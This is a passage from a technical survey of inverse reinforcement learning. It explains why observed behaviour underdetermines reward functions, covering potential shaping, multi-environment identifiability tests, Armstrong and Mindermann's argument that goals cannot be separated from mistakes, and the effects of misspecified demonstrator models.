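Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the whole feasible set for this kind of demonstrator, which they call entropy-regularised because it maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. For a policy π that takes every action with some probability, the compatible rewards are

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

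for any function v whatever. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward, and no other rewards fit.

The formula comes from rearranging the demonstrator model. A maximum causal entropy demonstrator chooses a with probability exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]), so (1/β) log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s). Replacing Q with the immediate reward plus the discounted future value, and solving for the reward, gives the formula with V in place of v. The demonstrations reveal π but not V, and any function v can replace V. When the resulting reward is substituted into the soft Bellman equation with v as the future value, the terms in v(s′) cancel, leaving v(s) + (1/β) log Σ π(a | s). This equals v(s), because the probabilities sum to 1 and the log of 1 is zero. Cao and colleagues also proved that the equation has no other solution, so v is the demonstrator's value function under that reward.

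We can reach the same answer by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward function has nk numbers. The policy's probabilities must add up to 1 in each state, so they provide only k − 1 independent numbers per state and leave n numbers undetermined. The stay-or-switch example has four rewards and two observed probabilities, which leaves two numbers undetermined. One is a constant added to every reward, and the other is the difference v(1) − v(0), which is 1 for the false reward above.

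Economists had found this result earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces it to work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 and stresses that it holds however rich the data are. Recent theorems apply the result more widely but do not shrink the set of possible rewards. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from finite lists of states and actions to very general spaces, including continuous ones. In these spaces, the observer also learns nothing about rewards on state-action pairs that the demonstrator has zero probability of reaching.

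### Picking one reward by convention

An algorithm that returns a single reward must choose a v. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) chooses it with a normalisation, an extra equation that only one reward in the feasible set satisfies. Economists commonly fix the reward of one action, such as doing nothing, at zero in every state. Machine-learning researchers often assume instead that the reward depends only on the current state.

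The table shows both conventions applied to the stay-or-switch demonstrator. All four rewards produce the same behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9. The last column gives the share of steps that would end in state 1 if the discount factor were 0.5.

| Reward | Stay in 0 | Switch to 1 | Stay in 1 | Switch to 0 | Share at 0.9 | Share at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 55% | 55% |
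| Shaped with v = (0, 1) | 0 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 55% | 45% |
| Staying fixed at zero | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 55% | 73% |
| Current state only | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 55% | 53% |

Neither convention recovers the true reward, because the true reward satisfies neither. Fixing "stay" at zero makes the agent favour state 1 far too strongly at 0.5. A convention is adequate for describing behaviour where the observer recorded it, but using it to predict behaviour elsewhere makes a factual claim about the demonstrator that needs its own evidence.

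If the reward depends only on the state, one environment can be enough. The lecture note's condition is that v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) is the same for every action only when v is constant. The stay-or-switch environment meets this condition because its two actions lead to different states. AIRL relies on a similar condition. Cao and colleagues found that its published version doesn't state the role of actions precisely and fails on some readings, and they supplied an exact one. When transitions are deterministic, two states are linked if a single state can lead to either. The observer can recover a state-only reward, up to a constant, exactly when chains of these links connect all the states.

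Other work narrows the set by assuming that the reward is simple. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes sparsity and low rank, roughly that a few numbers or patterns generate the whole reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks a member of the set by least squares and bounds the error in estimating that member when the policy is estimated from limited data. The least-squares choice may itself be far from the demonstrator's actual reward.

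### Watching the demonstrator somewhere else

The other way to shrink the set is to collect different data. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, classify the ambiguities by whether this could help. They assume an optimal demonstrator and a reward that depends only on the state. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment, so rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) always have the same optimal policies. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. They also include the constant reward in this category, because an agent that is indifferent to everything could behave like one that isn't in any number of experiments. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental unidentifiability, where two rewards fit the behaviour observed so far but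 would lead to different behaviour in another environment.

In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. This could mean that only x is rewarding, or that a square y on the way is also rewarding, but less so. The agent's behavior in a second maze, with the walls moved, shows that y also attracts it. In a third maze, the agent prefers y once x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If its discount factor were 0.8, y would have to be worth at least 0.8⁷ (about a fifth) as much as x.

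An experimenter who can build any environment can quickly remove all the experimental ambiguity. Amin and Singh's procedure first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the partner state. Its choice shows which of the two it values more. One experiment can test every pair at once, so each round halves the candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. In each remaining state, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Adjusting α until the agent is indifferent places that state on a scale from 0 to 1. For d states and a tolerance of ε, the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε). With 1,000 states and a tolerance of 0.001, the procedure takes about 30 experiments.

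Real experimenters have less freedom to change the environment. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only move the walls of a 10 × 10 maze, in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the best estimate they could get was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible was an effective way to identify the true one.

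#### Two discount factors

When the demonstrators are noisy, two sets of demonstrations are typically enough, as Cao and colleagues proved. The demonstrators must share a reward but differ in their discount factors or their environments. Each set of demonstrations gives its own formula for the reward, and the two formulas must agree:

(1/β) log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = (1/β) log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

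Each state-action pair gives one equation, and the unknowns are the two value functions. Cao and colleagues call the pair of problems value-distinguishing if the same shaping term can arise in both only when the function v that produces it is constant in at least one of them. If the pair is value-distinguishing, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant.

In the stay-or-switch example, suppose the observer watches at discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 and sees the same 55 per cent both times. Let d be v(1) − v(0). Because the choice frequencies are the same in both states, the formula makes any move from state 1 worth d more than a move from state 0 to the same destination. The reward is the same at both discount factors, so d must be too. The formula also makes ending in state 1 worth more than ending in state 0, by 0.2 − 0.9d at the first discount factor and 0.2 − 0.5d at the second.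 These are equal only if d = 0, which leaves the true reward plus a constant.

Cao and colleagues' condition is awkward to check in a large problem. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, the transition probabilities form a matrix Pₐ, with one row for each present state and one column for each next state. The test places I − γ₁P₁ₐ beside I − γ₂P₂ₐ, where I is the identity matrix, and stacks these blocks for all the actions. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the stack has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The rank is the number of independent equations, and the one missing from 2|S| corresponds to the constant.

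If only the discount factor differs, the test is simpler. The stacked differences between the first action's transition matrix and each of the others must have rank |S| − 1. For stay and switch there is one difference, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and its rank is 1, as two states require. If the switch did nothing, the difference would be zero and the test would fail.

Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and all had the required rank of 35. A grid of 100 squares also met the rank requirement, whether with two discount factors or with two levels of random drift in the agent's movements.

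Passing the test doesn't guarantee a good estimate from real data. Suppose sampling error makes the two log ratios in the example differ by 0.02, equally in both states. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the observer divides 0.02 by their difference, 0.4, and gets a d of 0.05. With 0.9 and 0.85, the difference is only 0.05, so d comes out as 0.4, twice the size of the bonus. Cao and colleagues warn about this sensitivity. Rolland and colleagues add that small errors in the transition probabilities can make a problem that fails the test appear to pass, and they give a safety margin to check against.

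The second set of demonstrations is harder to get in practice, because two people with different degrees of patience rarely want exactly the same thing. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person while the environment changes, as happens all the time in economics and finance.

#### What no number of environments can settle

Some problems fail the test no matter how many demonstrators the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues proved that this happens whenever part of the state, such as the weather, evolves unaffected by the demonstrator or the rest of the state. A farmer may enjoy sunshine for its own sake but cannot bring about more of it, so the farmer's choices never reveal this enjoyment.

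Knowing the form of the reward can make it recoverable when the demonstrations alone are not enough. Rolland and colleagues tested a standard model of a firm's investment decisions, in which productivity changes independently of the firm's actions. The model had 400 states, and two environments gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to recover the reward up to a constant. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, all of which were known. With that restriction, the observer could recover the reward exactly, including the constant.

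### Deadlines

So far the demonstrator's task has had no end. A deadline can make a single environment enough, provided that the reward doesn't change over time, because on the last step there is no future reward to compensate for shaping. In the stay-or-switch example, the true demonstrator still has a 55 per cent chance of ending its last step in state 1. An agent with the false reward would have only a 33 per cent chance, because in state 0 it would compare −0.7 for switching with 0 for staying, and in state 1 it would compare 0.3 for staying with 1 for switching. The last step therefore shows how the actions compare within each state, and the step before it shows how the states compare.

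Kim, Shiragur and colleagues found when demonstrations can identify the reward in deterministic environments where every state-action pair can eventually lead to every other. The lengths of the possible round trips must have no common factor greater than 1, and the time horizon must be long enough. An action that leaves the state unchanged is a round trip of length 1, so having one satisfies the first condition. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values to design a maze in which the mouse can stand still.

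The condition fails when the environment puts the agent on a fixed, repeating schedule. For example, a commuter might be at home on every even step and at work on every odd one, whatever else the commuter decides. Adding 1 to every reward at home and subtracting 1/γ from every reward at work then leaves behaviour unchanged, because each gain at home cancels against the discounted loss at work on the next step, and the timing is the same for every policy. Cao and colleagues extended the positive result to environments with random outcomes, as long as the actions vary enough in where they lead and the observer knows the reward for the final state.

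### When the ambiguity is harmless

Full identification is often more than the observer needs. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate treat both the evidence about a reward and the use made of it as things computed from the reward. The evidence might be the demonstrator's policy, and the use might be finding the best policy. Ambiguity about the reward is harmless if any two rewards that produce the same evidence also give the same result in use. For the boxes, rewards of (2, 1, 0) and (102, 101, 100) produce the same picks, and a learner should take a under either one. If the learner could instead leave the boxes alone and earn 50 elsewhere, it should leave them under the first reward and take a under the second.

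Skalse and Abate proved that demonstrations leave exactly the same ambiguity about the reward under noisy rationality as under maximum causal entropy. Part of this ambiguity is potential shaping. The rest arises when the reward also depends on the state an action leads to. For example, if a lottery ticket wins one time in ten, a reward of 10 for winning and 0 for losing has the same average as a reward of 1 either way, so the demonstrator would buy equally often under both. In the original environment, with the original discount factor, all the rewards that remain possible rank every policy in the same order, so a learner can optimise any of them. If the demonstrator is instead optimal and shows every action tied for best, the learner can work out which policies are optimal but, in all but the smallest problems, not how to rank the others.

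The harm comes when the environment changes. If the lottery starts to pay out every other time, a ticket is worth 5 under the first reward and still worth 1 under the second. Skalse and Abate proved that for all three demonstrator models, changing the transition probabilities in even one state removes the guarantee that the remaining rewards share their optimal policies. So does changing the discount factor, unless the actions make no difference to where the agent goes. They also found that after either change, however small, the remaining rewards can be as far apart as 1, the maximum on the scale they used. A large distance on this scale means that optimising one reward can perform very badly under the other.

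The stay-or-switch example shows how such a small change can have this effect. Moving the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89 turns v = (0, 1) into a penalty of 0.01 for ending in state 1, which is too small to matter. But the demonstrations put no limit on v, and with v = (0, 100) the penalty is 1, five times the true bonus. That reward gives -89.8 for switching to state 1 and +100 for leaving it, and most observers would dismiss it as absurd. The theorem is about the worst case, and an observer with good grounds for limiting the size of rewards is somewhat protected from it.

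More demonstrations can also make it safe to use a recovered reward in a new environment before they identify the true reward. Rolland and colleagues proved that every reward compatible with two demonstrators yields an optimal policy in a third environment if and only if a demonstrator there would not rule out any more rewards. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent. The agent can't control the wind, so no number of demonstrators could identify the reward. After four demonstrators, each facing a different wind pattern, further ones added no information, and a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal in winds that none of the four had faced.

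## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Every result so far assumes that the observer knows how the demonstrator turns a reward into choices. If the observer must infer this from the same demonstrations, it can attribute any choice to either the demonstrator's goals or the demonstrator's mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) made this difficulty precise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their demonstrator model, which they call a planner p, turns a reward function R into a policy p(R). A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows the environment and the demonstrator's complete policy, so more demonstrations would add nothing.

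### Any reward fits any behaviour

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

Suppose the demonstrator always picks box a. An observer can claim that the boxes are worth 0, 5 and 9 and that this demonstrator picks a whatever the boxes are worth, and no pick will contradict the claim. The picks hardly restrict the planner either. They rule out a planner only if no reward would make it always pick a.

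The same gap appears in the Bayesian formula. The probability of the behaviour under a given reward is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over planners. Ramachandran and Amir could compute it because they put all of P(p) on noisy rationality with a known β. An observer who has no P(p) has no likelihood, so Bayes' theorem can't start. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

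### How much a learner can lose

A learner has limited scope to hedge by finding a policy that does tolerably well under every reward. Armstrong and Mindermann take this limit from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong in unknown ways. For example, a house robot gets the maximum reading when it stands in the shower, because water short-circuits its sensor. If any reading could be wrong, the robot can't tell whether to distrust the readings in the shower or the readings everywhere else. Behaviour produced by an unknown planner is unreliable evidence about the reward in the same way.

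The proof pairs each reward with its reverse. Let every step's reward lie between 0 and 1, so that the reverse of R is 1 − R. A policy that collects a total of G under R over t steps collects t − G under the reverse. Write M and m for the highest and lowest totals that any policy can collect under R. The best total under the reverse is then t − m, and the policy's two regrets are

under R: M − G

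under 1 − R: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The evidence is the same for a reward R and its reverse, −R, so the learner can't adapt its policy to whichever is true. Let M and m be the highest and lowest expected returns that any policy can get under R. A policy's regrets under R and −R add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. M − m is also the most regret that any policy can have under R. For the reward with the largest M − m, this means that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

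With rewards of (1, 0.5, 0) for the boxes, the reverse is (0, 0.5, 1). Always taking a loses 0 per pick under one reward and 1 under the other, while always taking b loses 0.5 under either. If the observer allows every reward between 0 and 1, the best hedge is to spread the picks evenly, which still loses two thirds of a unit per pick when only one box has any value. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a case where the loss is exactly half. An agent moves between two states, only one of which carries reward, and without discounting it can do no better than alternate between them.

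This is a bound on the worst case over all rewards. The reversed reward is not a problem for an observer who can dismiss it as absurd, but the behaviour provides no reason to do so.

### Three explanations of "always a"

The same behaviour can also have ordinary explanations, though a planner that ignores its reward may seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three explanations from the policy alone, which they call degenerate. The table applies these to the demonstrator who always picks a, and adds the true explanation and its reverse.

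| Explanation | Planner | Reward of a, b, c | A learner with this reward picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Takes the best box | 2, 1, 0 | a |
| True, reversed | Takes the worst box | −2, −1, 0 | c |
| Greedy | Takes the highest immediate reward | 1, 0, 0 | a |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1, 0, 0 | b or c |
| Indifferent | Takes a whatever the reward | 0, 0, 0 | any box |

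The greedy explanation assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the demonstrator does and 0 to everything else. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* uses the same construction to show that any policy maximises some utility function. The greedy reward does no harm here, because a is the best box. But if the demonstrator always took b out of habit, the greedy reward would be (0, 1, 0) and the learner would always take b too. Because this explanation treats every action as correct, the learner ends up cloning the demonstrator's behaviour.

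A learner that accepts the anti-greedy explanation treats everything the demonstrator does as a mistake, so it avoids the best box. Under the indifferent explanation, the learner has no goal to pursue.

### Why more environments do not help

Amin and Singh could use new mazes to remove ambiguity because they knew that the agent was optimal. Shaped rewards also become detectable in new conditions.

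Observing the demonstrator in a changed environment does not rule out reversed rewards. Suppose the experimenter removes box a and the demonstrator takes b. The true explanation predicts this, but so does its reverse, in which b is worth −1, c is worth 0, and the planner takes the worst box. The indifferent planner's rule needs a small change, to "take a if it is there, otherwise b", but it still needs no reward. A complete policy can cover every environment if the state records which one the demonstrator is in, so all three constructions still work.

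Shah and colleagues considered assuming that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. Together with a preference for simple planners, this assumption rules out a planner invented for each task. But they point out that a demonstrator who maximises r still can't be distinguished from one who minimises −r, because both behave the same way in every environment.

### Why simplicity does not help

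Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists deal with that by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, fails here. They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, its Kolmogorov complexity K. The argument has two steps:

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes only a little extra code. So K(π) is at most slightly more than K(p, R), for every compatible pair.
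2. Anyone who has the policy can build a degenerate pair with a little extra code. For the indifferent pair, the code wraps the policy in a planner that ignores its input and adds a reward of zero.

Therefore even the simplest compatible pair is not much simpler than the degenerate ones. The reversed pair is also about as simple as the true one, because two minus signs turn one into the other.

The amount of extra code depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true planner and reward, and every other pair takes millions of characters. Occam's razor would then favour the true pair, but only because the designer had built that answer into the language. The complexities that two languages assign differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. In ordinary prediction,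 enough data outweighs this difference because wrong hypotheses keep making wrong predictions. Compatible pairs never make a wrong prediction about the demonstrator, so more data can't outweigh it here.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages. They list the operations that the constructions need, such as applying a planner to a reward, turning a policy into a reward, and flipping the signs of both the planner and the reward. A language is reasonable if none of these operations adds more than c bits of complexity, for some c that seems intuitively small. Standard languages seem to meet this condition. For instance, the greedy planner is a loop that goes through the actions and keeps the best one.

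Even a small c can matter, though. The usual simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so a pair that is 10 bits longer starts out about 1,000 times less probable. The prior could therefore strongly favour either the true reward or its reverse. Which of them is shorter might depend on whether the language has a built-in command for finding a maximum or a minimum, which is no evidence about what anyone wants.

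Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length seems to penalise the greedy explanation, because it has to run the policy once for every available action. But the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy itself, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a shortcut that lets the other two avoid this penalty if planners may read the reward's source code. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy planner.

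### What is proved and what is conjecture

The existence of a planner for every reward, the compatibility of the three degenerate pairs, and the regret bound are theorems. The claims about the complexity of the degenerate and reversed pairs are also theorems, given the definition of a c-reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann use "semi-formal" for the looser versions, which leave "reasonable" to intuition.

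Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is noticeably more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case preferring simpler explanations would favour the wrong answers. In one of their examples, seeing the last digits of their own social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of such a person must include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, across cultures and within them, and sometimes change their own minds. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the right pair of planner and reward contains a great deal of information that the policy does not, and that nobody has found a simple way to extract it despite centuries of trying.

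These arguments are the weakest part of the paper. They show that the right pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that generates it might well contain something like goals and a planning procedure. Extra information also doesn't always make a program longer. The laws of physics and a starting state determine what would have happened if events had gone differently, which a record of events does not, yet they may be the shortest way to generate that record. If the same is true of people, the right pair is as simple as any other, though the reversed pair would still differ from it in complexity by only a few bits.

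### Goal inference with unlimited data

Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in 2015, without a theorem, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open.

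If a learner only has to match an expert, accuracy is enough to judge its model of the expert. To do better than the expert, it must also identify which parts of the expert's behaviour to discard. Accuracy doesn't identify those parts, because a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes too. Christiano therefore calls the error model, which describes how the expert's behaviour departs from their goal, "the main affair."

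Christiano expected that error model to be hard to write down. People differ from rational agents by more than added noise, and the most principled answer to what the brain optimises is probably reproductive success, which is not the goal anyone is trying to infer. Christiano accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would for designing a city or running a company.

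### Assumptions that would be enough

People constantly infer one another's goals, often correctly, from failures as well as successes. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues gave a machine a version of this ability by assuming that the agent it observes plans a little, acts, and plans again. Under this assumption, an action that leads nowhere can still be evidence of a goal.

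Armstrong and Mindermann don't dispute this. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree about someone's goals must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational "normative assumptions". They hope that a small set of them, combined with enough data, would determine the rest.

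An obvious assumption to add is that demonstrators are close to optimal. Shah and colleagues use it to exclude the reversed reward, under which the demonstrator would be doing as badly as possible. But this excludes only the anti-greedy explanation. It doesn't exclude the indifferent one, because every policy is optimal for a reward of zero, or the greedy one, which makes the demonstrator perfectly optimal. A proposal in the online discussion *Reward learning summary* has a similar limitation. It would give more prior probability to planners that earn a lot on randomly chosen rewards, on the grounds that evolution favours them. This counts against the indifferent and anti-greedy planners, but it favours a planner that makes no mistakes, so a demonstrator who takes b out of habit again appears to want b.

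Adding simplicity back in at this point helps more. A contributor to *It is perfectly valid for programmers to use their own assumptions* argued that if human values are simple and people are good at fulfilling them, an observer can learn a lot about those values. The greedy reward contains a copy of the whole policy, so it is complex for a long and varied task. The reply in that exchange was that simplicity favours the conclusion that people have no preferences, and that treating them as noisily rational goes badly wrong. Requiring the behaviour to do much better than chance would exclude the zero reward, because no policy beats chance when every outcome is worth the same. But an observer looking for a simple goal that people pursue well may still mistakenly settle on something they want as a means, such as money.

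Another option is to learn the rewards of some tasks independently of the demonstrations. If the observer knows that the boxes hold 2, 1 and 0 coins and that the demonstrator wants coins, repeated picks from box a show that the demonstrator does not seek out the worst box. This helps only if the demonstrator makes the same kinds of mistake in the tasks with unknown rewards. Shah and colleagues, who used this approach, concede that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

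People still disagree about how many assumptions would be enough. In the comments on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a forum version of Armstrong's argument, one reader argued that everyday observations rule out the bad rewards. For example, someone holding a knife in the kitchen could stab themselves but makes a sandwich instead. Armstrong answered that any particular reward is easy to rule out, but that so many remain that adding enough constraints would amount to writing the right reward by hand. The reader replied that each test removes a great many rewards at once, and sketched a scoring rule without testing it. Armstrong also said that the aim was to make inverse reinforcement learning work, not to abandon it. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, Armstrong's later plan starts from "partial preferences", which are simple judgements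 that one thing is better than another within the model a person is using at the time. The plan then combines these into a utility function.

### Looking inside the demonstrator

The theorem is about behaviour, so an observer might do better by examining how the demonstrator reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, and Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. Her call fits two exactly opposite rewards. She may want the money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. If Alice were a program, someone reading the code could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad.

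That works only if the program's labels mean what they appear to mean, and a brain has no such labels. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises the same worry about finding goals inside AI systems. Behavioural measures depend on how the researcher has defined goals and agents, and those based on internal states depend on what the states mean.

Armstrong gives an example in which even an agent's full algorithm is not enough to determine its goals. A machine presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses another button until the outsider presses the switch again. The same code fits three interpretations. The machine may value pressing the first button, and the switch overrides it. It may value pressing the second, and the switch frees it to do so. Or the switch may change what it values.

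An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to infer its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume an agent that maximises a known quantity and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the settings where the observer has watched it. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments whose effects depend on blood pressure. They construct two internal models that the AI could have, both consistent with everything observed. If a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at the same level, one model puts the treatments' success rates at 20 and 80 per cent, and the other at 80 and 40 per cent, so the observer cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose. In other cases the observed data do rule out some choices, and they give an exact condition for when this happens.

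Inference becomes possible again once the observer assumes a particular model of how people think. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) assumes a specific model of how limited attention shapes planning, and uses it to infer biases in a driver's attention from their behaviour. The researchers tested the method in real traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, but the driving behaviour was synthetic, so the test could not show whether real drivers' attention works as the model assumes.

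## What a wrong demonstrator model does to the reward, and how to test for it

An observer can't identify the demonstrator model from behaviour alone, so they have to assume one, and no assumed model of a person is exactly right. Some errors in the model only rescale the inferred reward, while others change which action looks best.

### The overlooked box

Suppose the boxes still hold rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but box a is in a dark corner, so the demonstrator overlooks it in 60 per cent of trials. In those trials the demonstrator chooses between b and c. All choices are noisily rational with β = 1.

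When the demonstrator notices every box, the picks follow the familiar shares of 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent. When a goes unnoticed, b gets e / (e + 1), or 73.1 per cent, and c gets 26.9 per cent. The overall shares are

a: 0.4 × 66.5 = 26.6 per cent

b: 0.4 × 24.5 + 0.6 × 73.1 = 53.7 per cent

c: 0.4 × 9.0 + 0.6 × 26.9 = 19.7 per cent

An observer who assumes plain noisy rationality takes the log of 53.7/26.6 and concludes that b is worth 0.70 more than a, when b is actually worth 1 less. The observer still infers the correct gap of 1.00 between b and c, because overlooking a doesn't affect how the demonstrator compares the other two. The fitted rewards for a, b and c are therefore 0.30, 1 and 0.

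More data only makes the observer more certain of this. The standard error of the 0.70 estimate is about 0.24 after 100 picks, 0.07 after 1,000 and 0.007 after 100,000.

A learner that optimises the fitted reward takes box b every time and earns 1 per pick. The demonstrator averages 1.07, so copying the demonstrator would have done better. The learner does no better than choosing boxes at random, which also earns 1 per pick on average.

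In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), Freedman, Shah and Dragan study the general form of this error, in which the observer is wrong about the set of options the demonstrator chose from. They find that some versions do no harm on average, while others seriously distort the inferred reward.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far a demonstrator can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward goes wrong, assuming unlimited data. Their first criterion is that the inferred reward must have the same optimal policies as the true one.

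Noisy rationality does fairly well by this criterion. It requires only that the demonstrator take every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. If the demonstrator overlooked box a in only 30 per cent of trials, a would still be the most common pick, at 46.6 per cent against 39.1 per cent for b. The fitted reward for a would exceed that for b by 0.18 instead of 1, but the learner would still take a. If the demonstrator overlooked a in more than about 37 per cent of trials, the fit would rank b above a.

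Their second criterion is that the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones. Under noisy rationality, the only error that still allows this is a wrong β. The 30 per cent case fails because the fitted rewards for a, b and c are 1.18, 1 and 0. A coin toss between a and c is really as good as b, but its fitted value is 0.59, compared with 1 for b. This matters if something prevents the learner from taking a.

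Under the second criterion, maximum causal entropy likewise tolerates only a wrong weight on entropy, its counterpart of β. The optimality model tolerates no error under either criterion. The two noisy models aren't interchangeable in longer tasks. An observer who assumes noisy rationality would misread the caution of a maximum causal entropy demonstrator, such as the walker who keeps away from the cliff.

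*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a demonstrator consistently pursues a slightly wrong reward, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the demonstrator does. This requires that a single reward close to the true one explain the demonstrator's behavior in every environment, so the result doesn't cover a demonstrator who overlooks a box, whose behavior no single reward explains.

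#### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

None of the standard demonstrator models is robust to an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Under the definition in the 2022 theorems, a reward is wrong even if its optimal policies differ only slightly from the true reward's, so the theorems did not show whether a small error does much damage. To answer that, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. They proved that an arbitrarily small error in either quantity can put the inferred reward about 0.5 or more from the true one.

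As with a change of environment, very large shaping terms cause the damage, and an observer may have reason to rule them out. If the observer knows that the stay-or-switch reward is a bonus of unknown size for ending in state 1, they infer the correct value of 0.2 whatever discount factor they assume, because the demonstrator's 55 per cent doesn't depend on the discount factor.

Skalse and Abate also proved that, if the observer allows every reward function, a tiny change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward. For example, a noisily rational demonstrator takes box a 33.6 per cent of the time when the rewards are (0.01, 0, 0), and 33.1 per cent of the time when they are the opposite, (−0.01, 0, 0). Requiring the rewards to have a certain size doesn't help, because adding the same constant to every box's reward can achieve that size without affecting the picks. However, the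 demonstrator in this example barely cares which box it gets. The theorem covers all demonstrators at once, and one with strong preferences is much harder to misread this way.

### How tiny errors can be both disastrous and harmless

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved two results that seem to conflict. They measured the demonstrator model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real behaviour, and the inferred reward's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

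The first result applies to any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. Hong and colleagues construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state and under every reward, yet the error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible error.

In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers earn more. The observer assumes the demonstrator is noisily rational. The real demonstrator is too, unless θ is below 0.001, in which case it favours a tiny interval around one action by a factor of a billion. If that action is 1 and the observer sees it, the observer infers that θ is near 1 when it is actually near 0. The divergence stays small because the interval is narrow. At a width of 10⁻¹², the demonstrator picks from it less than once in 1,000 tries.

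This is also the example's weakness, because the demonstrator would hardly ever produce the observed action even though it has the highest probability density. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is adversarial and unlikely to arise in practice.

Their second result is an upper bound:

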